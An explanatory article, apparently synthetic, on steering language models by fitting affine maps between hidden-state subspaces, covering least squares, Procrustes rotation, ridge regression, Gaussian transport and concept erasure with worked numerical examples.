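# Steering language models by mapping one representation subspace onto another

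## What does it mean to steer a model by aligning subspaces?

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights (the parameters learned in training). In the most common version, a researcher adds a constant list of numbers at some point in the computation, and the text becomes angrier, more polite, or switches to another language. Steering by subspace alignment replaces the constant with a fitted function intended to map one family of internal states, such as those the model produces for English text, onto another, such as those for French.

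"Alignment" here means lining up one set of points with another. This geometric sense is unrelated to whether an AI system shares human values.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from information about the other tokens, and adds it to that token's list. Researchers often call this running list the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

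A hidden state, also called an activation or a representation, is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) studies XLM-R, a multilingual model with twelve layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore produces 240 hidden states. Each one is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so we can ask how far apart two of them lie, or what shape a thousand of them form.

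### Properties as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes a property of its input as a direction in this space. An early example dates from 2013, when researchers noticed that the vector for "queen" lay close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female offset, and that the same offset worked for other pairs. But offsets like this did not always work. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one (Lee, Canby et al., 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

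The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because several models place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is testable only when it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They also find that a large share of papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, without testing it for the case at hand.

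Those tools correspond to different senses of "linear". The survey takes three of these senses from work by Park, Choe and Veitch on pairs of words that differ in one concept: the differences within the pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They found that English to French was among the concepts that behave linearly. But their theory covers only a model's last layer, and steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

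A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. What a probe finds depends a good deal on which distinction it is trained to make, and also on context. Probes on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The probe separated them cleanly in an empty conversation, but after a message announcing "opposite day" and a couple of inverted answers, it classified the non-factual answers as factual.

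A steering vector is a fixed vector v added to a model's hidden states during generation, h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early method that needed only one pair of texts and subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love". The widely used method now is the difference in means, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). Researchers collect hidden states from many texts that show a property and many that lack it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging mostly cancels irrelevant variation among the texts while preserving whatever separates the two groups.

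Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used the same vectors to read a model's hidden states and to steer it. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities whose hidden states pointed along the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71). Adding that vector on the tokens describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The steering result is more informative than the correlation because it shows that adding the vectors changes the model's choices,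 while a probe can pick up information the model never uses.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why a probe's weights and a steering vector are different things, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If the hidden states are rescaled so that one coordinate is twice as large, the steering vector's entry for that coordinate must double to produce the same change, while the probe's weight must halve to produce the same reading. So the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for inducing it.

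### From a vector to a map

A linear subspace is a flat region that passes through the origin, the point where every number is zero. If hidden states had only three numbers, each could be pictured as a point in a room, with the origin at a corner of the floor. The floor would then be a two-dimensional linear subspace. A tabletop is also flat and two-dimensional, but it is shifted away from the origin, so it is an affine subspace, not a linear one.

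Chang and colleagues described the geometry of each of 88 languages with an affine subspace, defined by the mean of the language's hidden states and the directions in which those states vary most. The median subspace had 335 of the 768 available dimensions. Moving each hidden state to the nearest point in its own language's subspace made XLM-R's predictions only slightly worse, so these subspaces hold most of what the model needs for each language.

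A steering vector slides everything in the room by the same amount in the same direction. With v = (2, 1), the point (1, 0) goes to (3, 1) and the point (0, 3) goes to (2, 4). An affine map, h' = hW + b, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W before adding a constant vector b. Let W double the second coordinate and let b be (2, 0). Then (1, 0) goes to (3, 0), a push of (2, 0), while (0, 3) goes to (2, 6), a push of (2, 3). In general the push is

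h' − h = h(W − I) + b,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it was. The first term depends on the hidden state. If W equals I it vanishes, and what remains is an ordinary steering vector.

One reason to vary the push is that a constant vector moves a noun and a verb identically, while turning English into French plausibly calls for different changes to each. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language* (2025) reports that adding the same vector at every step can also make a model repeat one word over and over, and proposes gradually reducing the vector's strength as the text goes on. This changes the size of the push but not its direction. Even a constant push does not have a constant effect on the text, because later layers process the shifted states differently in different contexts.

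Artem Herasymenko first described such a map as an alignment of subspaces, in a post on the forum LessWrong about "Iterative Matrix Steering". The post describes the fit as mapping a model's English geometry onto its French geometry, or its factual geometry onto a counterfactual one. Herasymenko tried the method on a small open model, in one case to make the model assert that the Moon is made of cheese.

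*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) had already defined affine steering as a function that applies hW + b to hidden states with an unwanted property and leaves the others unchanged. It also proved that adding a constant vector is optimal if the goal is only to make the means of the two groups coincide while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by squared distance. The matrix W is therefore useful only if it does something beyond moving the mean.

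### Three claims in one phrase

"Mapping English geometry onto French geometry" can mean at least three things, some of which are much stronger claims than others. In the table, R is a rotation or reflection, and the last column gives the number of free parameters when hidden states have 768 entries.

| Claim | Form of the map | What the map preserves | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + b | Distances, angles and orientation | 768 |
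| Rotation | hR + b | Distances and angles | 295,296 |
| Affine | hW + b | Straight lines, and dimension if W is invertible | 590,592 |

On the shift claim, adding the same vector to the representation of every English sentence, with no rotation, would give the representation of its French translation. In *Steering large language models*, Wendler (2024) states the assumption behind this, which is that a hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept, a part for the language and a remainder. If everything except the language part has the same average in both languages, subtracting one language's mean hidden state from the other's leaves exactly the difference between the two language parts. Wendler ends by asking whether linear regression would do better.

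Two groups of points differ by a shift if they match once the difference between their means is removed. Finding a difference in means is not enough to show this, since any two groups can have one. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) subtracts each language's mean from the representations of its sentences, assuming that the language-specific part is similar in all of them. A more demanding test compares each text with its own translation and checks whether the difference is similar from pair to pair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimates language subspaces in both ways, from the means of eleven languages and from differences within sets of translated problems, and treats agreement between the estimates as a sign that neither method created the pattern. Even then, the differences do not reflect language alone, because translation also changes the wording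 and the way the text splits into tokens.

The rotation claim allows the map to rotate or reflect the representations as well as shift them. Distances stay the same, so if two English sentences have representations that are close together, the representations of their French translations are equally close. The affine claim also allows the map to stretch and shear the space. Points on a straight line stay on a straight line, but two neighbouring points may end up far apart. If the matrix is not invertible, the map can even collapse the whole subspace onto a line.

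Each claim is weaker than the one above it in the table because it rules out less. A shift is a rotation through zero degrees followed by a shift, and a rotation is one kind of matrix, so evidence for a shift supports all three claims, while a good affine fit supports only the last. Similarly, Yao and colleagues note that a cosine or a distance is informative about two representations only if the comparison treats angles or lengths as meaningful, which the affine claim does not. The weaker claims are also easier to satisfy by accident. Some affine map will almost always fit up to 769 pairs of hidden states of this size perfectly, whatever they represent, so the claim needs testing on pairs that were not used to fit the map.

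If the shift claim were exactly true, a steering vector would be enough and no matrix would be needed. If only the affine claim holds, a matrix may be useful, but saying that the languages have "the same geometry" would be an overstatement. The following sections sort the evidence by which of the three claims it supports.

### Subspace alignment before language models

The term comes from computer vision. In *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation Using Subspace Alignment*, Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2013) wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image to work on another kind that had no labels. A typical pair is photographs from a good camera and pictures from a webcam.

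Their extended version, *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation* (2014), sets out the steps. After standardising the data, one runs principal component analysis on each kind of image, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and keeps the top d directions from each. These form the columns of two matrices, X_S for the source and X_T for the target. The method then looks for the d × d matrix M that makes X_S M as close as possible to X_T, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences between entries. Because the columns of X_S are perpendicular and have length one, the answer is simply

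M = X_SᵀX_T.

Each entry of M is the cosine of the angle between one source direction and one target direction. If the two subspaces have the same basis, M is the identity. A source image y, written as a row vector, has coordinates yX_S M, and a target image y has coordinates yX_T. A classifier trained on the source images in these coordinates can then label the target images.

This procedure matches the axes of two clouds of points. It doesn't use information about which source image corresponds to which target image, or control where any individual point ends up. The steering method instead starts from paired examples, such as a sentence and its translation, and fits a regression that picks W and b to map the hidden state of one member of each pair close to that of the other. The pairs add information that the subspaces lack, since two languages could occupy the same subspace with their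 sentences arranged quite differently inside it. But the regression never computes a subspace for either language, and it returns a matrix whether or not the two languages have matching subspaces. "Subspace alignment" is therefore a hypothesis about why the fitted map works, and it has to be checked separately from the fit.

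## How is the map between two sets of hidden states computed?

To fit the map, a researcher runs pairs of texts through the model, records one hidden state per text, and solves a regression using an explicit formula. This doesn't require training the model, and fitting the map takes a few seconds on a laptop, according to Herasymenko's post. Most potential problems come from the choice of text pairs, hidden states, or λ, a number in the formula that limits how closely the map can fit the data.

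From here on, a prime on a matrix means its transpose, in which rows become columns. The steered hidden state keeps the name h'.

### Choosing pairs, layers and tokens

*Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) maps weaker languages onto English using 500 translated sentence pairs sampled per language, from news commentary where possible. Replacing these with 500 professionally translated sentences raised the steered model's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 48.2 to 50.9. Some of that gain may come from similarity of subject and style, because the professionally translated sentences and the test sentences belong to the same collection.

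Other properties need other kinds of pairs. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) pairs the hidden states for one input under two prompts, so that only the prompt differs. To map between two models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) runs the same neutral sentences through both and pairs the resulting hidden states.

Researchers usually fit a separate map for each layer, since the same direction can have different meanings at different depths. Choosing which token's hidden state to use is harder, because a sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens and so have no natural one-to-one pairing. Wang and colleagues use the last token, which in a model that processes text from left to right is the only one whose hidden state is computed from the whole sentence. Another option is to average over all the tokens. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment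 Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) use an average that gives later tokens more weight, because their hidden states are computed from more of the sentence.

A third option is to pair individual words. Kulshreshtha, Redondo-García and Chang (2020), in *Cross-lingual Alignment Methods for Multilingual BERT*, used word-matching software to pair words in 30,000 parallel sentences per language pair, and averaged the hidden states of each word's pieces. They also tried pairs from bilingual dictionaries. These require a single representation for each word, so they averaged over all the word's occurrences, which merges different senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. Pairs from parallel sentences generally worked better than dictionary pairs.

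Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues compared several of these choices in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), for a map meant to make Google's Gemma 2 less toxic. They gave each coordinate its own slope and offset and fit the map without pairs. With last-token states, toxic output fell from 4.2% to 0.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 53.1 to 48.5. With averages over tokens, toxic output fell to 0.7% and the exam score only to 51.9. The average looks like the safer default for that task, though the comparison covers one small model.

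A map fitted on averaged hidden states usually acts on individual ones at inference. Individual states vary more than averages, so they may lie outside the range that the fit covered.

### Subtracting the means

The n pairs of hidden states form two matrices, X and Y. Row i of X is the source state from pair i, and row i of Y is the target state from the same pair. Before solving for W, the researcher subtracts the mean source state x̄ from every row of X and the mean target state ȳ from every row of Y.

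Suppose a model had only two numbers in each hidden state, and we had four pairs, with means x̄ = (3, 1) and ȳ = (5, 4):

| Source | Partner | Source, centred | Partner, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (5, 6) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| (3, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (6, 4) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Adding a steering vector equal to the difference in means, (2, 3), only shifts the source points so that their mean matches the target mean. The centred source points therefore do not change. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are each a squared distance of 8 from their partners, and the other two are each a squared distance of 2 from theirs, so the mean squared error is 5.

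Once W is known, the constant in the map h' = hW + b follows from the means:

b = ȳ − x̄W.

This choice of b maps the source mean to the target mean for any W. In general, b is not the steering vector, and the two are equal only if W leaves the source mean unchanged.

Centring matters most for rotations, because a rotation about the origin cannot align two sets of points whose means lie at different distances from the origin. Kulshreshtha and colleagues subtract the source mean, rotate, and add the target mean, a correction they made after earlier work found that hidden states from different languages cluster around different means in multilingual BERT. In our example, the best rotation or reflection for the uncentred points is a reflection with a mean squared error of about 13, far worse than the steering vector's.

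Wang and colleagues fit a matrix to uncentred states with no constant term, so their map must send zero to zero. On our four pairs, this leaves an error of 4.9, although an affine map would fit them perfectly. The error may be smaller in practice, because hidden states with thousands of coordinates often all have nearly the same value along some directions, and the matrix can use such a direction in place of the constant term.

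If some pairs are held out for testing, the means should come only from the pairs used to fit the map. For example, *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) maps Korean emotion words onto English ones and centres the test words with the means of the training words.

### Least squares

Ordinary least squares chooses the W that minimises the sum of squared differences between the entries of XW and those of Y. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives X'XW = X'Y, and so

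W = (X'X)⁻¹X'Y.

Apart from a factor of n, X'X is the covariance of the source states, and X'Y is the cross-covariance, which measures how much each source coordinate varies together with each target coordinate. In the example, X'X has rows (8, 0) and (0, 2), because the squared first coordinates sum to 8 and the squared second coordinates to 2. X'Y has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). Multiplying X'Y by the inverse of X'X divides its first row by 8 and its second by 2, so W has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

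This matrix rotates vectors by 90 degrees, sending (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0) with zero error. Since x̄W = (−1, 3), the constant is b = (6, 1). The map takes the original source state (5, 1) to (−1, 5) + (6, 1) = (5, 6), which is exactly the target state it is paired with. The steering vector would have taken it to (7, 4).

The formula fails when there are fewer pairs than coordinates, because X'X then has no inverse. The best W is also no longer unique, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues fit 500 pairs on BLOOMZ-7B1, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so they cannot have applied their published formula literally. A common remedy is the minimum-norm solution, which is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among all those that fit equally well.

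### The Procrustes rotation

To stop the map from stretching anything, we can minimise the same error but allow only matrices with W'W = I, which are the rotations and reflections. These preserve the lengths of the rows of X, so the error depends on W only through the sum of the products of matching entries of XW and Y. The best W makes this sum as large as possible.

The answer comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. For the cross-covariance,

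X'Y = UΣV',

where Σ is diagonal and its entries, the singular values, are zero or positive. The overlap is then a weighted sum of the diagonal entries of V'W'U, with the singular values as weights. V'W'U is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when they are all 1 along the diagonal. This happens when

W = UV'.

The formula thus keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch between them.

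In the example, U can be the identity, Σ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, and V' has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so W is the same quarter turn as before. Least squares gives the same W as Procrustes here only because the partners are a rotated copy of the source points. If every partner were twice as far from the target mean, least squares would double the entries of W and still fit perfectly, but the best rotation would leave an error of 2.5.

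The method also works for two models whose hidden states differ in length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses a rectangular version of UV' in that case. If the map goes from the shorter states to the longer ones, it preserves all distances. In the other direction, it has to drop some dimensions.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, and the solution is

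W = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'Y.

Adding λ to the diagonal of X'X makes the matrix invertible for any λ above zero. The penalty does not apply to the constant b. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that centring both sets of data first removes the constant from the problem.

Setting λ = 8 raises the diagonal of X'X in our example from 8 and 2 to 16 and 10. W then has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0). Its nonzero entries are 0.5 and 0.2 times their least-squares values, so it maps (2, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−0.2, 0). The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.82.

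The same thing happens with any number of dimensions. Hastie uses the singular value decomposition of X to show that ridge treats each principal direction of the source states separately. If the squared coordinates along one such direction add up to d², the penalty multiplies the least-squares fit in that direction by

d² / (d² + λ).

Directions along which the source states vary little therefore fade first.

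There is a good statistical reason for this, which is that a slope is less reliable when the data behind it cover a narrow range. If noise displaces the partner of (0, 1) by one unit, the least-squares slope in that direction changes by 0.5. The same noise in the partner of (2, 0) changes the slope in its direction by only 0.25. With λ = 8, the changes are 0.1 and 0.125, so the penalty largely removes the extra sensitivity. But if the property we want to change lies along a direction in which the data vary little, ridge will suppress it along with the noise.

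Uneven shrinking also changes angles. The quarter turn sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2), while ridge with λ = 8 sends it to (−0.2, 1), which points about 15 degrees away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this kind of distortion explains why their affine map, fitted with ridge, was worse than the rotation at finding each sentence's correct partner by direction, even though it had a lower squared error.

When there are fewer pairs than coordinates, ridge has a side effect that matters for steering. After centring, 500 pairs span at most 499 directions. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the other 3,597 or more get a slope of zero, and anything a new hidden state contains along them disappears. The Procrustes formula gives those directions a rotation, but an arbitrary one, since the data do not determine it. Having few pairs does at least make the computation cheap, because ridge then has an equivalent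 form,

W = X'(XX' + λI)⁻¹Y,

which requires inverting a 500 × 500 matrix instead of one with 4,096 rows and columns.

The effect of a given λ depends on the size of X'X. If we repeated each of our four pairs 100 times, X'X would be 100 times larger, and λ = 8 would shrink the slopes only to 0.99 and 0.96 of their fitted size. For this reason, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares maps for carrying steering vectors from one model to another, scales its penalty to the variance of the source. Researchers usually try many values of λ and keep the one whose map best predicts held-out pairs. Zhou and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 10,000.

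### What happens when λ is very large?

As λ grows, X'X becomes negligible relative to λI, and W approaches X'Y/λ. In the example, this matrix has rows (0, 8/λ) and (−2/λ, 0). W therefore shrinks toward zero but keeps the pattern of the cross-covariance.

The pattern is related to the Procrustes rotation, since both come from X'Y. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes heavy regularisation as pulling ridge towards the rotation, and in one setting where validation chose a λ near this limit, the rotation kept 85% of ridge's effect on the receiving model. The two maps still differ, because one slope in our limiting matrix is four times the other, and the matrix becomes a quarter turn only when both singular values are replaced with 1.

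The shrinking has a more drastic consequence. With W at zero, b = ȳ − x̄W becomes ȳ, and the map is

h' = ȳ.

The map sends every hidden state to the target mean, whatever the input. If it mapped English to French, it would replace the representation of each English sentence with the same average French state.

This outcome is a result of penalising W itself, which treats zero as the natural default. For steering, a more sensible default is to leave the hidden state alone, which corresponds to W = I. So we can penalise the departure from the identity instead. Writing W = I + D and penalising the squared entries of D turns the problem into a ridge regression of the differences Y − X on X:

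D = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'(Y − X).

As λ grows, D goes to zero, W goes to I and b goes to ȳ − x̄. The map becomes

h' = h + ȳ − x̄,

the ordinary difference-in-means steering vector. For intermediate values, the map carries each point part of the way to where least squares would put it. With λ = 8, the point (2, 0) goes to (1, 1), halfway to its partner, and (0, 1) goes to (−0.2, 0.8), a fifth of the way. Directions that the pairs never covered keep their values apart from the constant shift, where ordinary ridge would have erased them.

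| Map, on centred points | (2, 0) goes to | (0, 1) goes to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the means only (W = I) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Least squares or Procrustes | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 8 | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0) | 0.82 |
| Ridge towards the identity, λ = 8 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.8) | 1.64 |
| Everything to the target mean (W = 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.5 |

In this example, mapping every point to the target mean gives a lower squared error than the steering vector, although it destroys all the information in the input. The steering vector would have the lower error if the partners resembled their source points more closely. Either way, squared error is a poor guide to whether the model can still use the steered state.

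Both limits are existing steering methods. Rodríguez and colleagues write ten methods in the form ωa + β, where a is one coordinate of a hidden state. One early method has ω = 0 and sets β to the target mean. Seven have ω = 1, and three of those set β to the difference in means.

Herasymenko describes centred ridge regression with λ above 1,500 and says that a penalty this strong "keeps only the Principal Semantic Component". The formula implies only that ridge shrinks the fit least in the directions where the source states vary most, and these need not be the semantic ones. If λ were large enough, the map would also give every token nearly the same hidden state at that layer. That should make fluent writing impossible, yet Herasymenko's model wrote fluently. Either λ was not very large compared with X'X, or the map changed only some of the coordinates.

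### Applying the map at one layer or several

At inference, a small piece of code intercepts the hidden state h at the chosen layer and passes hW + b on in its place. A strength setting s between 0 and 1 can blend the two, as in the method of Rodríguez and colleagues:

h' = (1 − s)h + s(hW + b).

When they want to suppress a property, they also leave unchanged any value outside the range seen during fitting, because a linear map extrapolates without limit. Wang and colleagues instead add a multiple α of the mapped state to the original, h + αhW, and do so only at the last token of the input. Even with a perfect W and α = 1, the result is the sum of the source state and its English counterpart, so the method does not strictly replace one with the other.

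Steering at several layers is more complicated because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Suppose the layer after our example layer adds nothing, so both layers have the same hidden states without steering. Fitting a map at each layer on unsteered runs then gives the same quarter turn at both. If we apply both maps, including their constants, the first correctly moves the original source state (5, 1) to (5, 6), but the second then moves it to (0, 6). The mean squared error over the four pairs is 18, the same as without steering. Steering vectors at both layers would also overshoot, because they would add the difference in means twice.

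Fitting the maps in layer order avoids this problem. One fits the map for the earliest layer, runs the source texts again with that map switched on, and fits the next map to the hidden states that now reach the next layer. In the example, these states already match their partners, so least squares returns W = I and b = 0, and the later map changes nothing. Ordinary ridge with a large λ would still shrink the states towards the mean, while ridge towards the identity would leave them unchanged.

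Herasymenko fits layers in order, which is why the method's name includes "iterative", and Rodríguez and colleagues do the same. Wang and colleagues learn all their matrices before intervening. *TopoSteer* (2026), which deals with choosing layers for steering vectors, points out that measurements on the unsteered model may no longer describe it after the first change. Its sequential version repeats the measurements before each new injection, which requires one pass through the data per steered layer instead of one in total.

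How much this matters in practice is less clear than the toy case suggests. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted their maps both ways and compared the toxicity of the steered models. On Gemma 2, fitting in order gave lower toxicity in all four comparisons on both of their measures (for example, 5.1% toxic output against 5.8%), but the differences were within the measurement error. On Llama 3, by the measure used in that example, fitting in order lowered toxicity for the version that only shifts the mean (5.6% against 6.7%) and made no real difference for the one with slopes (6.7% against 6.6%).

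Even when the maps are fitted in order, each one is fitted to make the whole change at its own layer, without accounting for what later layers could do better. *LinEAS* (2025) says that the sequential approach only partly resolves the inconsistencies between layers, and it optimises the maps for all layers together. This allows trade-offs between layers but is slower than fitting each layer separately.

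## When does steering need a matrix and not just a vector?

Paired regression requires knowing which target state corresponds to each source state. Most of the theory of affine steering starts instead with two unpaired groups of hidden states, such as those for toxic and non-toxic text. The aim is to find the smallest change that makes the source group resemble the target group. Adding a vector is enough to match the groups' means, but matching their spread generally requires a matrix.

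### Matching the means

Singh and colleagues proved that adding a constant vector is the smallest change that matches two means. This is because any map that matches the means must produce an average change equal to the difference between them. The average squared change is the squared length of that difference plus the variance of the individual changes around it. Only the variance depends on the map, and it is zero when every hidden state moves by the same amount.

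Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that two groups have the same mean exactly when no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess, for any convex measure of error. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's mean, so when the means are equal, the average scores are too.

Nonlinear classifiers can use differences in the shape of distributions even when their means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that small neural networks may still recover a property after the means are made equal, and that even a linear score may carry some information about how states rank. This matters for steering because the later layers of a language model are also nonlinear.

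### Matching the spread

Suppose the source states have covariance S and the target states have covariance T. Multiplying row vectors by W turns S into W'SW, so matching the target's spread requires W'SW = T. Singh and colleagues showed that the smallest change that matches both means and covariances is

W = R⁻¹(RTR)^½R⁻¹ and b = ȳ − x̄W,

where R is the square root of S (the symmetric matrix with RR = S) and the power ½ also denotes a matrix square root. If both covariances are diagonal, the formula simply multiplies each coordinate by the target's standard deviation divided by the source's.

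The same map appears in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. If both groups are Gaussian, and so fully described by their means and covariances, W and b move one onto the other with the smallest average squared distance. If they are not Gaussian, the map still matches the means and covariances, but the mapped group may differ from the target in other ways.

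Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that steering needs only the difference-in-means vector when T equals S. In that case RTR is S squared, its square root is S, and W = R⁻¹SR⁻¹ = I. They also argue that real hidden states often form several clusters, such as different kinds of harmful request, so neither one shift nor one Gaussian describes them well. Their method blends shifts between clusters, which makes the push depend on the input without fitting a single matrix to the whole group.

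Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, reach the same condition from a different starting point. They take the classifier that best separates two Gaussian groups and push each hidden state in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest. In our notation the push is proportional to

(ȳ − h)T⁻¹ − (x̄ − h)S⁻¹,

a pull towards the target mean and a push away from the source mean. When the covariances are equal, the terms in h cancel and the push is the constant (ȳ − x̄)S⁻¹. So both derivations give a constant vector for equal covariances, but not the same one. Optimal transport gives the difference in means, while Zhu and Khalili get the direction of a linear probe, because raising a classifier's score and moving a cloud cheaply are different goals.

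Singh and colleagues tested whether matching covariances helps in practice. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to predict people's professions from hidden states for short online biographies. They measured bias as the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession, before and after steering the male biographies towards the female ones.

| Model | No steering | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
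|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

The matrix reduced the gap further for all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. In a similar experiment on dialect and sentiment, though, the matrix did about as well as the shift.

They also steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, changing only hidden states that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The toxicity rate fell from 25% to 16% with the shift and to 9% with the matrix. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with the matrix. The matrix removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better at equal fluency.

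The covariances are also hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and, like X'X in least squares, it has no inverse when there are too few examples. Singh and colleagues reduced Llama's hidden states to 768 coordinates for the biography experiment. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026), which applies Gaussian transport to models that describe images, works in a small subspace and also shrinks each covariance towards a multiple of the identity. Zhu and Khalili use shrinkage too, and note that in the limit it gives the difference-in-means direction. So with little data, a matrix method may end up close to steering with a vector.

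### The right cloud with the wrong partners

Matching two clouds of points does not ensure that each source point maps to its paired target point. In the four-point example, the source points have variances of 2 and 0.5 along the two axes, and the target points have variances of 0.5 and 2. Gaussian transport therefore multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 2.

This reproduces the target cloud exactly, since the four source points land on the four target points, but each source point lands on the wrong target. For example, the centred source point (2, 0) goes to (1, 0), which is the partner of (0, −1), instead of to its own partner, (0, 2).

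| Map | Covariance matched? | Average squared movement | Average squared distance from partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | No | 13 | 5 |
| Gaussian transport | Yes | 14 | 5 |
| Quarter turn, from paired regression | Yes | 18 | 0 |

By the last column, Gaussian transport is no better than the steering vector. If the points were English sentences and their French translations, every steered state would be an ordinary French state that represents the wrong sentence. A test that only checked for fluent French would miss the problem.

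The transport matrix W is symmetric and positive definite, so it can stretch or squeeze the cloud along perpendicular axes but cannot rotate it. Transport recovers the true relation between the pairs if that relation is a stretch of this kind, but if it includes a rotation, transport finds a different map that produces the same cloud while moving the points less. With a perfectly round cloud, transport would miss the rotation entirely, because rotating the cloud leaves its covariance unchanged. It would reduce to a plain shift, however large the rotation between the pairs.

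Matching the means and covariances also doesn't determine a unique matrix. If K is the square root of T, then R⁻¹QK matches the covariances for any rotation or reflection Q. In 4,096 dimensions, choosing Q means choosing about 8.4 million numbers. Optimal transport chooses them by minimising movement, and paired regression uses the pairs.

How much the pairing matters depends on the task. A toxic sentence has no unique non-toxic counterpart, so moving its representation to a sensible point nearby may be good enough, and a small move is more likely to preserve the topic. Translation needs the pairs because each input has a right answer.

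### Removing or replacing a concept

The results so far apply when we steer only the source group, which requires recognising its members while the model runs. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this in the biography experiment, and it identified gender with 96.8% accuracy. If we instead apply one map to every hidden state, a shift moves both groups' means by the same amount, so we need a matrix to bring them together and remove the concept.

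LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest such change. It requires the steered states to have zero covariance with the concept's label, and among all affine maps that satisfy this it minimises the average squared change. Let μ be the mean of all hidden states, C their covariance, and m₁ the mean of the states that have the concept, minus μ. For a yes/no concept and an invertible C, the formula reduces to

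h' = h − r(h)m₁, with r(h) = (h − μ)C⁻¹m₁' / (m₁C⁻¹m₁').

The number r(h) is a linear measure of how strongly the concept is present. It averages 1 over states with the concept and 0 over all states. Subtracting r(h)m₁ from h moves the mean of each group to μ. Although the map is a matrix, it moves every hidden state along the same line, and the matrix determines only how far and in which direction.

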